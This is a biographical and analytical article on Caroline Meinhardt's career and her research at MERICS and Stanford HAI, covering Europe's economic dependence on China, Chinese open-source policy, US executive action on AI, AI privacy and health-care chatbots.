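# Caroline Meinhardt: career and research on China's technology policy and AI governance

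## From Chinese studies in Cambridge to AI policy research at Stanford

Caroline Meinhardt is a policy researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and Chinese technology policy. She is Senior Policy Research Manager at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which publishes AI research and advises policymakers. Before Stanford, she spent close to five years in Beijing and Berlin, first as a consultant to multinational companies and then as an analyst of Chinese industrial policy (the subsidies, targets and rules the government uses to steer industries). Her publications cover Europe's economic ties to China, US AI policy, privacy, health care and AI for languages with little digital text. Since late 2025, she has also written about Chinese AI models and countries that want more control over the AI they use.

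Stanford HAI listed Meinhardt as Policy Research Manager in August 2026 and as Senior Policy Research Manager on its *Caroline Meinhardt* page by November 2026. Stanford University's *Caroline Meinhardt* page, her entry in the university-wide directory, still gives the earlier title. Most likely, HAI changed her title between those two months and the directory has not been updated since. Under either title, she manages the institute's policy research initiatives. The directory lists her research interests as the difficulties of putting AI regulation into practice, the governance of large AI models, health care AI, and different countries' approaches to governing AI.

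### Cambridge, Beijing and Berlin

Meinhardt took her first degree in Chinese Studies at the University of Cambridge and was also a visiting student at Peking University in Beijing. The *Caroline Meinhardt* page of MERICS, the Berlin think tank where she later worked, lists the Cambridge degree as an MA, while her Stanford University biography lists a bachelor's. Both can be right, because Cambridge lets holders of its bachelor's degree become Masters of Arts about six years after they began their studies, without another course or examination. Neither biography mentions that she did this, but if she did, the MA does not represent a separate period of graduate study.

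The first job listed in Meinhardt's biographies was as a project consultant at APCO Worldwide in Beijing, where she advised multinational clients on Chinese regulation. APCO is a public affairs consultancy, which helps companies deal with governments, regulators and public opinion. It opened in China in 1989, one of the first consultancies to do so according to its *Greater China* page, and has offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong.

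Neither MERICS nor Stanford says when Meinhardt worked at APCO. According to Stanford FSI's *Caroline Meinhardt* page, written while she was a student at Stanford, she had worked in Beijing and Berlin for "nearly five years" before she arrived. If she arrived in 2021, as the length of her master's programme suggests, she started at APCO in about 2016 or 2017.

From APCO she went to the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank that studies contemporary China. According to Baito's short profile, *Mercator Institute for China Studies*, the private Mercator Foundation set it up as a non-profit in 2013, with headquarters in Berlin and a second office in Brussels. MERICS writes mainly for people in European politics and business who make decisions about China. Meinhardt continued to explain Chinese policy there, as she had for individual clients at APCO, but now she did so in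 public and often with advice to the European Union.

*Towards a "Principles First Approach" in Europe's China Policy* (Huotari, Weidenfeld and Wessling, 2020) listed Meinhardt as an Analyst at MERICS in September 2020 and gave her field as China's industrial policy and global supply chains, especially in emerging technologies. The same list included a Junior Analyst, and MERICS also had Senior Analysts, so hers was a middle rank. She was the sole author of a chapter in the volume on Europe's economic vulnerabilities.

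Two further publications help to date her stay. On 14 January 2021 MERICS and the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, a lobby for European companies there, published *Decoupling* (2021), a report on what it costs business when China and other large economies cut ties with each other. Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and seven colleagues wrote it, four of the nine from the chamber and five, including Meinhardt, from MERICS. She presented the chapters on trade and innovation in short interviews with co-authors from the chamber. The last dated piece is a May 2021 slide deck on open-source technology in China, *China's Open-Source Tech Development* (2021), which she wrote with Rebecca Arcesati, a fellow analyst. Meinhardt was therefore at MERICS for at least eight months, and probably a good deal longer, since these dates show only when work came out. MERICS now lists her as a former analyst.

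### The move to AI governance

Meinhardt has also been a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches how governments and companies should handle AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* explains that the organisation exists because governments and companies feel pressure to act on AI but have few concrete proposals and struggle to find experts who could write them. Its fellowships train such experts. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, that year's fellows spent three months on a supervised research project and included both people early in their careers and established professionals new to the field. Meinhardt's fellowship was earlier, and its terms may have differed.

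The fellowship is harder to date than the other steps in her career. It does not appear in her MERICS biography of September 2020 but does appear in one that DigiChina published while she was a student at Stanford, so it probably took place between the two. The DigiChina biography mentions it in the same sentence as her research on how China governs technologies such as AI, which may have been the subject of the fellowship.

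At Stanford she specialised in cyber policy and security in the Ford Dorsey Master's in International Policy, class of 2023, a programme of the university's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). Second-year students take a two-quarter course, the Policy Change Studio, in which they work with an outside organisation on a real policy problem. Stanford FSI's *Master's Students Tackle Policy Projects Around the Globe* describes the 2023 cohort's projects. As a second-year student in 2023, she would have started in 2021, soon after her last dated work at MERICS.

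While she studied, she also held research positions at HAI and at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied the abuse of online platforms. One summer she was an intern at the video-call company Zoom on its Trust and Safety team, the kind of team that writes and enforces a platform's rules against misuse. None of these three positions was about China, the subject of both her earlier jobs.

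She kept a link to her earlier focus on China through DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy documents and analyses them from the originals. Its topics include semiconductors, cross-border data transfers and the e-CNY, the Chinese central bank's digital currency.

HAI was a young institution. In its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), its two directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, compared its first three years to life in a start-up. Alongside research and teaching, it runs a policy programme that publishes papers, holds courses for policymakers and finds placements for students. Students in one of its fellowships spend a summer working full time at a host organisation such as the National Science Foundation, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Names 12 Tech Ethics Policy Fellows*.

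The first publication that Stanford HAI lists under Meinhardt's name is a submission to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about companies that collect and exploit personal data. It dates from 21 November 2022, when she was still a student. The next, on 2 November 2023, dealt with President Biden's executive order on AI. A tracker of that order followed within two weeks, and her name has appeared on several publications a year since then. She must have moved from student researcher to staff member around the time she graduated, but the publications do not show the exact month.

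### How HAI makes a policy publication

By November 2026, HAI's site listed Meinhardt as an author on 20 publications: five white papers, four issue briefs, five responses to government requests and six shorter articles that HAI files as news. Another article, on the regulation of mental health AI, appears on the site's *Regulation, Policy, Governance* page but not on her own page.

When a government agency is planning a rule or a strategy, it may request public comment on a subject and by a deadline it chooses. Meinhardt is the first author of the response that Stanford HAI and two other Stanford groups submitted in March 2025, when the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan (Stanford HAI, 2025). The submission begins with four numbered recommendations, followed by the reasons for them. She has also worked on responses to the US Agency for International Development and, twice, to the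 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

In an issue brief, researchers choose the problem themselves, describe it and recommend what to do. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) put their main points before the introduction, where a hurried official will see them. They wrote that companies have more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and build models 50 times as large, and that governments should therefore keep investing in AI for the public sector.

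White papers are the longest of the three forms and are usually based on a larger piece of research, such as a survey of a whole field or a check on whether federal agencies have done what the law requires. The distinction between white papers and issue briefs is loose. HAI labels many of its publications "Quick Read" or "Deep Dive", and all five of Meinhardt's white papers are deep dives, but so are two of her four briefs.

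The news articles are written more quickly and often give an initial analysis of a government decision within days of its release. Some are based on meetings, including two by Meinhardt on discussions that HAI held among policymakers, academics, health care providers, AI developers and patient advocates.

Staff researchers, professors and students write these publications together, in a mix that depends on the subject. Meinhardt has been on such teams both as a student and as a staff member. Sixteen people signed the FDA response of October 2026, including the radiologist Curtis Langlotz and the health law scholar Michelle Mello. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Most of the other author lists are not alphabetical, and Meinhardt comes first on eight of the twenty publications, a position that usually goes to the person who led the writing. She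 wrote none of the twenty alone, and the smallest team, for a white paper on privacy, had two members, so the arguments in each publication belong to all its authors.

### Collaborators

Seven co-authors matter most for the subjects she has worked on. The counts below come from HAI's web pages, which can leave out names. For example, the page for the brief on academia lists six authors, but the brief itself also lists Fei-Fei Li.

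| Co-author | Field | Publications shared | Main shared subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Zhang | AI policy, at HAI | 13 | US AI policy, health care, AI in poorer countries |
| Daniel E. Ho | Law; head of RegLab, a Stanford group that works with government agencies | 6 | How federal agencies carry out orders on AI |
| Russell Wald | Technology policy; former head of HAI's policy programme | 6 | The 2023 executive order, public sector AI |
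| Elena Cryst | Technology policy, at HAI | 5 | US AI policy, languages, AI sovereignty |
| Juan N. Pava | AI policy, at HAI | 5 | Languages, AI sovereignty |
| Jennifer King | Privacy and data policy, at HAI | 4 | Privacy, the AI Action Plan |
| Graham Webster | Chinese technology policy; editor of DigiChina | 1 | Chinese open-weight models |

Zhang co-wrote twelve of Meinhardt's thirteen publications up to July 2025, most of them about what the US government was doing or should do. Zhang co-wrote only one of the seven since then, a brief on world models, which are AI systems that learn how physical surroundings behave. Pava co-wrote three of the seven, more than any other co-author, and two of those are about AI sovereignty, which means a country's control over the AI it uses.

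Webster appears on only one publication, "Beyond DeepSeek", which is the closest to Meinhardt's earlier career. It covers Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify, and came out in December 2025. It was the first publication on her HAI list with China in its title, four and a half years after the slide deck at MERICS.

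## Research at MERICS on Europe's dependence on China and on Chinese open source

Meinhardt's two main publications at MERICS deal with the risks of relying on foreign suppliers. In September 2020 she wrote about Europe's reliance on China. In May 2021 she and Rebecca Arcesati wrote about China's attempts to rely less on American technology.

### "Safe interdependence"

The 2020 chapter, which MERICS published as *Safe interdependence*, starts with the first months of Covid-19. Chinese factories closed in late January 2020, and European manufacturers, especially carmakers and electronics companies, ran short of parts. Europe then lacked drug ingredients, protective equipment and ventilators just as the virus arrived. Many politicians wanted to move supply chains away from China. Meinhardt agreed that the shortages had exposed serious weaknesses, but she thought it "rash" to conclude that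 Europe should cut back its economic ties with China across the board.

Those ties are a case of economic interdependence, in which each side relies on the other for goods, technology or markets, often unequally. Meinhardt argued that the Chinese government had managed this interdependence for at least 15 years. It encouraged foreign companies to bring their factories and know-how to China, which made the country a supplier that others could hardly do without. It also replaced foreign parts and technology with Chinese ones, an aim it stated openly in its industrial plan Made in China 2025. The government could use the resulting imbalance in dependence as leverage, and Meinhardt wrote that threats against European governments and companies were already increasing.

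Meinhardt argued that Europe's trade as a whole depended on China "less than most people think". In 2018, EU member states sent on average 2.4% of their exports to China and nearly two thirds to the EU's single market. Even Germany, which many considered the most vulnerable to Chinese pressure, sold only 7.1% of its exports to China, against 59% to the single market. She suspected that the impression of overdependence came from a few large companies, such as German carmakers, and noted that China had rarely carried out its threats to shut European companies out.

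These figures are a good answer to the fear that China might stop buying from Europe, though Germany's looks less modest when sales within the single market are excluded, since China took about 17% of the rest. They show little about what would happen if China stopped selling to Europe, which was the problem in 2020. Meinhardt gave no comparable figure for imports as a whole and instead examined the critical goods one by one.

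Medicines were the most worrying case in the MERICS chapter. China supplied 80 to 90% of the world's active ingredients for antibiotics. European makers of generic drugs bought about 90% of their ingredients from China and India, and India relied on China for 70% of its own. A European company that switched from a Chinese supplier to an Indian one might still depend on Chinese factories. The EU also imported half of its protective equipment and 71% of its masks from China in 2018. It had to import all its rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons, and most came from China.

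Chinese companies were strong at every stage of lithium-ion battery production, from refining graphite and cobalt to making the finished cells. They made 61% of the world's cells, and Europe made about 3%. Both shares come from 2018 publications cited in the chapter's endnotes, so they were already old when the chapter came out. Newer figures would not have settled how dependent Europe was, because Chinese companies were building many of the new battery factories in Europe. Border closures would disrupt supply from these factories less than imports, but the Chinese owners would still control the technology.

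Meinhardt used 5G to show that China depended on foreign technology too. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, said that two thirds of the commercial 5G networks outside China used its products. But its base stations needed programmable chips from the US companies Xilinx and Intel, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC used American and Dutch technology to make the chips that Huawei designed itself. When the US tightened its export controls, Huawei risked losing both kinds of chip. In a chart printed with the chapter, Huotari and colleagues also listed silicon wafers, which China bought from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany.

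Europe therefore had some leverage too, since China needed European chipmaking equipment and specialised machinery. That leverage is weaker than China's, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has, while patients notice a shortage of antibiotics within weeks or months.

Meinhardt wanted the EU to start by auditing where countries and companies depended on China, and to agree on which goods were critical. For those goods, she recommended finding more suppliers, building up stocks, working with allies and, in some cases, moving production. She advised against aiming for complete self-sufficiency, which she thought unrealistic because supply chains are so complex and China is so good at manufacturing. Trade with China had also helped in the pandemic, because when European factories closed, Chinese ones had already reopened and could keep supplying goods.

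She also proposed an "economic security council", or equivalent bodies, where member states and the EU would make policy on issues that span technology, trade and security, and agree on how serious a risk was. Without such agreement, one government may treat a Chinese supplier as a risk while another signs a contract with it. She pointed to East Asian countries as a model because they resisted political pressure from China while keeping trade stable.

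### What the EU has done since

The EU adopted its first economic security strategy in 2023. In it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, described the risks and set out three responses: promoting competitiveness, protecting against threats and working with partners. *Governing Economic Security* (Jarlebring, 2026) points out that the strategy proposed no new institutions.

The European Commission's follow-up, *Strengthening EU economic security* (December 2025), comes closer to Meinhardt's audit. The Commission promised to speed up its mapping of dependencies and listed the signs of a dangerous one, such as a single country outside the EU controlling at least 60% of supply. By that measure, masks in 2018 would qualify, but protective equipment as a whole would not. A product does not have to show every sign, however, and another is that the supplying country has already used economic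 dependence as a weapon or threatened to. Much of what Europe buys from China could qualify on that ground alone, so the list does not settle which goods are critical. The Commission also lacked data, and gave itself until the end of September 2026 to work out how far an existing emergency law allowed it to collect supply-chain information from individual companies.

The Commission recommended that each member state appoint a senior economic security adviser, rather than proposing a council, and said it would bring the advisers together regularly. It also planned an information hub and more exchange through its network with national governments. These measures could partly achieve what Meinhardt had in mind, since officials who see the same information are more likely to agree about a risk, but they give no one the power to take decisions for the EU. The European Policy Centre (EPC), a think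 tank in Brussels, thought the advisers were "sorely needed" but still wanted an Economic Security Council with the power to act.

Jarlebring doubts that member states would give up that much control. Common product standards are easy to keep to because every country gains from following them. But reducing dependence costs money, and each country is tempted to leave the expense to the others while it keeps buying cheaply from China. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, and the 27 governments want to keep control of security themselves. He prefers a stronger network of senior officials, with smaller groups of willing countries for the most demanding projects. His objection applies to a council that could bind governments, but much less to one that only assessed risks. Meinhardt did not say which she meant.

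The EU has also set targets for making more at home, though they fall short of self-sufficiency. They include a 20% share of the world chip market by 2030 and the capacity to make 40% of key clean technologies. The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission proposed in March 2026, is closer to the protectionism that Meinhardt had warned against. It would require electric vehicles that are publicly purchased or subsidized to get at least 70% of their non-battery parts, by value, from the EU.

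In June 2026, the Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called for an instrument that would make companies in critical sectors look for other suppliers (Gijs, *EU trade chief calls for tool to diversify supply away from China*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a law for this purpose but said it might prove unnecessary if companies diversified voluntarily (The News International, *EU moves to propose diversification law to cut reliance on China*, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the plan is part of the Commission's programme for 2027 (*EU's reported China deterrence plans risk hurting competitiveness*, 2026).

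European businesses fear the cost and question which sectors the Commission will choose, according to Euronews' *EU's push to reduce reliance on China could come at a price* (2026). Meinhardt had expected these concerns. In 2020 companies were already worried about the expense of new supply chains, which could take years to build, and many planned to keep manufacturing in China for Chinese customers. She advised the EU to plan any changes in close consultation with companies, but recommended nothing as strong as a legal duty to diversify.

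Rare earths, one of the weaknesses she had identified, had become an urgent problem by then. In July 2026 the Commission was setting up an emergency task force, partly because a temporary arrangement on China's rare-earth export controls was due to expire in October, according to *EU's reported China trade risk task force reflects Brussels' strategic anxiety* (Ma, 2026). In November it announced a European Corporation on Critical Raw Materials. "Independence is our priority for Europe's economy", it wrote in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). This goal is more ambitious than safe interdependence, although the Commission still wants more trade partners, as Meinhardt did.

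### Open source as industrial policy

Two more of Meinhardt's MERICS publications date from 2021. MERICS lists an industries briefing that she wrote with Alexander Brown and Gregor Sebastian, probably in June. The other is the primer on open source that she wrote with Arcesati, which describes China's dependence rather than Europe's.

Open source means publishing a technology's source code or design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. In *China bets on open-source technologies to boost domestic innovation*, Arcesati and Meinhardt (2021) explained that the value of open source to the Chinese government became obvious in May 2019, when Huawei lost its licence for Google's Android operating system because of US restrictions. The owner of a program can stop licensing it, but code that is already public is much harder to withdraw, and US export controls had largely exempted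 open source. Chinese companies could therefore keep using foreign technology and pay less in licence fees.

The government did not count on this lasting, so it also supported Chinese projects that companies could fall back on if the US extended its controls. The idea was older than the dispute with Washington. In 1999 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux, with state money, to replace Microsoft Windows. By March 2021 the national five-year plan included open-source algorithms for AI.

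The primer's MATLAB example is not evidence that the US could cut off open-source code, because MATLAB is a commercial product. Arcesati and Meinhardt list it among open-source languages in their slides. Students at Chinese universities that the US had blacklisted for military ties lost access to the program, which is used for technical computing, in June 2020. A better example is Iran, where developers lost access to GitHub, the American website where programmers store and share code, in July 2019 because of US sanctions. Although much of the code was free, the website was subject to US law.

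In the summer of 2020, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology chose Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub, to build an independent code-hosting platform. In June of that year, Huawei set up the OpenAtom Foundation, China's first open-source foundation, under the ministry's supervision. Its members included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Open-source foundations manage projects' intellectual property on neutral terms and help with funding and administration. The dominant ones were American-led.

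Baidu had released PaddlePaddle in 2016. It is a deep-learning framework, a set of tools for building and training AI models, and competes with Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. In hardware, China adopted the international project RISC-V to reduce its dependence. RISC-V is a free specification of the basic instructions a processor carries out, so companies can design chips without a licence from Intel or Arm. Shanghai's government subsidised companies that worked with it. But RISC-V doesn't replace the factories that make advanced chips, and those factories were Huawei's weak point in the 2020 chapter.

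Arcesati and Meinhardt thought the policy's success was still uncertain. Chinese users were already the second most active group on GitHub, after Americans, but the Chinese alternatives were far behind. Gitee had over 5 million registered members, while GitHub had over 56 million users. PaddlePaddle trailed TensorFlow by a factor of eight in a comparison of projects on GitHub, and its use was declining. That comparison may understate PaddlePaddle's use, since it leaves out projects that Chinese companies keep on Gitee or on their own servers. RISC-V might need many years to compete with Intel's general-purpose chips.

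They also warned that the government could undermine its own policy. Open source depends on people sharing work freely, and Chinese censors had interfered with that before. In 2013 they temporarily blocked GitHub over a plug-in for buying train tickets, which angered Chinese programmers. If the government forced developers to use Gitee instead of GitHub, they would lose contact with the people abroad whose code they learned from and built on, and the best developers might leave.

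Later events supported the warning about censorship. In May 2022 Gitee hid public projects and announced that its staff would have to review code before publication. This gave programmers who had a choice a new reason to prefer GitHub, which passed 100 million users in January 2023.

Separation has gone better for China in some areas than the two authors feared. Huawei gave the basic code of HarmonyOS, its replacement for Android, to the OpenAtom Foundation, and in October 2024 it launched a version that no longer runs Android apps. But Huawei had lost its Android licence and had little choice, and its many Chinese customers gave app developers a reason to support the new system. Chinese AI companies have done best by staying connected. DeepSeek and Alibaba released the models that made them known abroad on GitHub and Hugging Face, both American platforms, with code written for PyTorch rather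 than PaddlePaddle.

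## Research at Stanford on US AI policy, privacy, health care and languages

At MERICS, Meinhardt had studied governments' plans for technology. Much of her early work at Stanford examined whether US agencies carried out the president's instructions on AI.

HAI and RegLab already had a method for checking this. In 2022, researchers there, not including Meinhardt, reviewed two executive orders and a law on AI from the first Trump administration. Executive orders are presidential instructions to the federal government that need no vote in Congress. The researchers found "weak and inconsistent implementation", according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, and had trouble telling from public records what agencies had done.

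### Splitting an executive order into 150 tasks

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered far more than the earlier ones, including the safety of powerful models, federal hiring, immigration, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. On 16 November Meinhardt and eight co-authors published a spreadsheet that divided the order into 150 requirements. Each requirement had a row listing its wording, its policy area, the agency responsible, the agencies that had to help, any deadline, any related laws and any duty to consult the public or report.

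In *By the Numbers* (2023), a Stanford HAI article accompanying a tracker of the US executive order on AI, Meinhardt and her co-authors found that 108 of the order's 150 requirements had specific deadlines, 94% of them within a year. They suspected that the White House was in a hurry partly because a new president could revoke the order. They also expected the deadlines to help, since agencies had carried out the dated parts of earlier orders more often than the undated parts, or had at least left more public evidence of doing so.

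More than 50 federal bodies had to lead on at least one task. White House offices had 25 tasks and the Department of Commerce had 24. The most common subject was hiring people with AI skills, with 21 tasks, and the government needed such people to carry out many of the others. The authors pointed out that these counts give a small task the same weight as a large one.

The first major deadline was 28 January 2024, 90 days after the order. The White House announced that agencies had completed everything due by then. To check this, the Stanford researchers used three columns in the tracker, for the White House's account, the responsible agency's account and what an outsider could verify. They marked a requirement "implemented" only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet.

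The columns differed, for example, on the order's requirement that the Commerce Department make companies report on their training plans, security and safety tests for the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The White House listed this as done, but Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because the department had not said which companies had to report and would have to keep collecting the information.

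In Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), Meinhardt and six co-authors examined the 21 requirements of the executive order on AI that were due and that the White House called complete. They could verify that 11 were fully implemented and eight were in progress, but found no conclusive evidence for the other two. They could not trace one item, a working group on AI at the Department of Transportation, beyond the White House fact sheet. They accepted that some secrecy was reasonable, for instance about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but saw no such reason for it in this case.

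The researchers presented this as a 90% success rate, which counts unfinished work as a success. HAI's later summary gives 52%, the share they could confirm as complete. The lower figure is the better test of the White House's claim, which used the word "completed". At 180 days, the researchers confirmed 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%.

Even the lower figure is weak evidence that agencies had left work undone. Government Executive (2024) reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked 13 management and hiring requirements due by the end of March 2024 and found that agencies had met all of them. GAO chose a small set of requirements and can ask agencies for internal records, while the Stanford researchers relied on public information. Their tracker therefore mainly measures how much the public could check. They last updated it in June 2024,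 before the July and October deadlines, so it has no final score for the order.

### What 266 agencies did

The tracker had followed separate tasks, most of them for a particular agency. The next study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), covered a few duties that applied across the government. Meinhardt was the third of its six authors. Using information public by 20 October 2024, they checked whether each of 266 agencies had named a Chief AI Officer, whether it had published a plan for following the White House's rules on using AI, and how much money it had requested for this work. They also interviewed some of the officers anonymously.

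Only 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30%, had publicly named an officer. That figure makes the government look worse than it was, because many of the 266 are parts of larger departments and an agency could appoint an officer without announcing it. Among agencies with no parent agency, the share was 76%, and 33 of the 35 largest agencies had named an officer.

Of the 80 officers, 71 already had another senior job, such as running the agency's computer systems. Only the Department of Justice had brought in someone from outside government, a computer science professor. Just over half had worked in technology outside government, but few had specialised in AI. Wang and colleagues worried that officers with two jobs would neglect AI. Some of the officers they interviewed disagreed, at least for small agencies, which might not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post. The concern is more serious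 in large agencies, because their officers also had to answer questions from Congress and the press.

Agencies did better at publishing plans. Of the 35 largest, 30 (86%) had published a plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the rules. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the AI plans required by a 2019 order, though the two groups of agencies are not the same. The 86% also leaves out small agencies. Counting all agencies, and treating a department's plan as covering its parts, lowers the share to about 64%, which is still a large improvement.

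Many of the plans gave little detail. Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 25 had written guidance for staff on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked. The Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from outside generative AI services to protect personal data, while the State Department required a person to review all generative AI output. Agencies that gave no details may still have had safeguards, because the rules did not require them to cover every point in the plan. Wang and colleagues did not have the White House's template, so they reconstructed their 18 scoring criteria from phrases that recurred in the plans.

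Funding was a clearer problem. Only 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI in their 2025 budget requests, and 60 of those gave it a separate line item. The Department of Defense requested $435 million for its chief AI office. Other agencies' requests for such an office averaged $270,000, and those that requested support staff for the officer asked for one to nine people. Some agencies may have paid for AI work from their general technology budgets, which the researchers could not see. But agencies also complained in their plans about funding, and the Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

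Wang and colleagues concluded that the government had made substantial progress but risked "compliance theater", in which agencies complete the paperwork and change little else. The interviews support this worry more than the figures do, because the researchers counted officers and documents but did not test whether either made the use of AI better or safer. They suggested adapting the requirements to how prepared each agency was. The officers already had their own council, and the researchers suggested setting up ways for the staff who did most of the work to share what they learned.

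The white paper came out on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump revoked the order. In April the White House budget office replaced the memorandum behind the agencies' plans, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

The compliance rates therefore describe rules that lasted less than 15 months, and nobody can find out whether the plans of autumn 2024 would have worked. The rates are still a useful baseline for later policies. Biden's order did not cause the shortages of money and AI expertise, so they could hold back a Republican policy too. Some duties survived because Congress had put them into law. Since 2022, for example, a statute has required agencies to publish lists of how they use AI.

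### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the Stanford submission. The next day, Meinhardt and four colleagues assessed the plan in Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares the Stanford submission's requests with the article's findings.

| Subject | Request in March 2025 | Plan of July 2025 |
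|---|---|---|
| Open models | Keep them available and fund research into safeguards | Strong endorsement, with efforts to help smaller businesses adopt them |
| Science | Steady federal funding for basic research and a fully funded National AI Research Resource | Renewed support for the resource, but a heavy reliance on private infrastructure |
| Evidence about risks | Disclosure by developers, reports of harmful incidents and legal protection for outside testers | Government-led model evaluations and a centre for sharing information on cyber threats |
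| Government capacity | A wider role for Chief AI Officers, with more money and technical staff | Recognition of the officers, but no clear commitment of new money |
| States | Share expertise with states and learn from them | Federal funding decisions that take account of how "pro-innovation" a state's policies are |

The closest match was on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The Stanford authors argued that broad restrictions would isolate American developers and leave more of the world using Chinese models. In a passage of the plan quoted by FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, the White House similarly argued that open models had "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards. The similarity does not show that the submission influenced the plan, because the White House received many other submissions and may already have favoured open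 models.

On science, the Stanford authors and the White House both supported the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing power and data. The Stanford authors had wanted it partly to stop AI development from being concentrated in a few companies. They welcomed the White House's support but thought the plan still left too much to the private sector and too little to universities and non-profit laboratories.

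Meinhardt and her colleagues differed most from the White House on protecting the public. They found no clear federal commitment to protect people from fraud, discrimination, privacy violations or child sexual exploitation involving AI. They hoped the planned centre for cyber threats might lead to a system for reporting harmful incidents, but the White House had not promised one.

The submission had recommended that federal agencies cooperate with states writing their own AI laws by offering them guidance. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, described the plan as "another attempt to stop states from enacting their own AI regulation". The Stanford commentary mentioned the funding provision but did not criticise it, which is surprising given the submission's recommendation.

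The commentary was more critical about implementation, the subject of the tracker. The plan was only advisory, unlike Biden's order. About a third of its 103 actions had no lead agency, and none had a timeline. A researcher using the tracker's method would therefore have had trouble filling in the columns for the responsible agency and the deadline, which are needed to tell whether an agency is late.

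### Privacy when AI needs data

Meinhardt's first HAI publication, a 2022 submission with Jennifer King as lead author, was about privacy. In a much longer white paper, *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt (2024) argued that existing privacy laws limit some uses of data in AI but cannot protect people from the growing demand for data.

Most of these laws are based on the Fair Information Practices, a set of principles from the early 1970s. The principles were written for government records, on the assumption that a state must collect data about its citizens for taxes or benefits. They gave people the right to know about their records, correct them and prevent their use for other purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law apply similar principles to companies. Both also require companies to collect only the data they need and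 use it only for the purpose they stated.

King and Meinhardt thought this gave individuals too much to do. A company can often collect data first and leave people to object later, and nobody has time to deal with hundreds of companies. AI makes protecting personal data even harder, because developers copy text and pictures from across the internet. People may not know that a model was trained on their data, so they cannot ask for its removal. A right to delete one's own data also does not prevent a model from inferring things about people whose data it never contained, because it can do so from data about others like them.

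A dispute in Italy showed the power and limits of existing law. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority demanded that OpenAI block ChatGPT for users in Italy. OpenAI then explained how it used personal data and let people opt out of having theirs used for training. It also let them erase information they considered wrong, but said that correcting it was technically impossible, although the GDPR gives people a right to correction.

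The white paper also covers China, whose 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from the GDPR. King and Meinhardt noted that the law restricted data collection by companies but, in practice, not state surveillance. In 2022, the government fined the ride-hailing company Didi, partly under this law. The unusual size of the fine suggested that the government was also using the law to control large technology companies.

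King and Meinhardt recommended requiring companies to ask before collecting data, instead of waiting for people to object. Their best example was Apple, which in 2021 began to make iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites. About 70% of users refused, by one industry estimate. With an earlier version of the setting, users had to find it and switch it on themselves. The example is good evidence that people protect their privacy when it is easy, but it is less useful as a model for AI because it covers advertising data rather than text that a developer has already copied from the web.

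Asking people for consent too often can also backfire, as cookie notices did on European websites. King and Meinhardt therefore wanted people to set their preferences once, in software that passes them on. California already requires many companies to honor a browser signal of this kind when users do not want their data sold.

They wanted developers to document where training data came from and whether the people concerned had consented, but advised against prescribing a particular format yet because the methods were still immature. Their most ambitious proposal was for data intermediaries, organisations that would negotiate with companies on behalf of many people at once and have a legal duty to act in their members' interests. They admitted that without new technical standards and tight regulation, the intermediaries might become another kind of data broker.

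King and Meinhardt argued that these measures would not cripple the AI industry, and that slower progress in some areas "may be a feature, not a bug", given the concerns about safety. They added that smaller, carefully chosen datasets can sometimes replace huge ones, but their examples do not quite prove this. The chatbot Koala used a small set of curated conversations, but its developers built it on LLaMA, which Meta had trained on vast amounts of web text. OpenAI's models generated the children's stories in TinyStories. Both projects therefore still depended on the large-scale scraping that the white paper criticises.

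The safety argument is stronger, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks faster AI development is worth the loss of privacy. Asking permission could also favour the largest technology companies, which have collected consumer data for 15 years or more, over newcomers that would have to start from nothing. To address this, King and Meinhardt proposed public and private investment in ethically sourced datasets that smaller developers could also use.

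### Chatbots as therapists

Rules that predate AI are also a problem in health care. In December 2025, Meinhardt and five co-authors responded to an FDA request for comments on AI-enabled medical devices. According to Stanford HAI, their response recommended ways to reduce the harm from AI chatbots that people use as therapists.

Such chatbots are hard for the FDA to regulate because its authority over software depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. A chatbot sold to treat depression is a medical device, but a general assistant usually is not, even if many users confide in it as they would in a therapist. Stricter rules for devices would therefore not cover many of the chatbots people turn to, and might encourage companies to avoid medical claims without changing their products.

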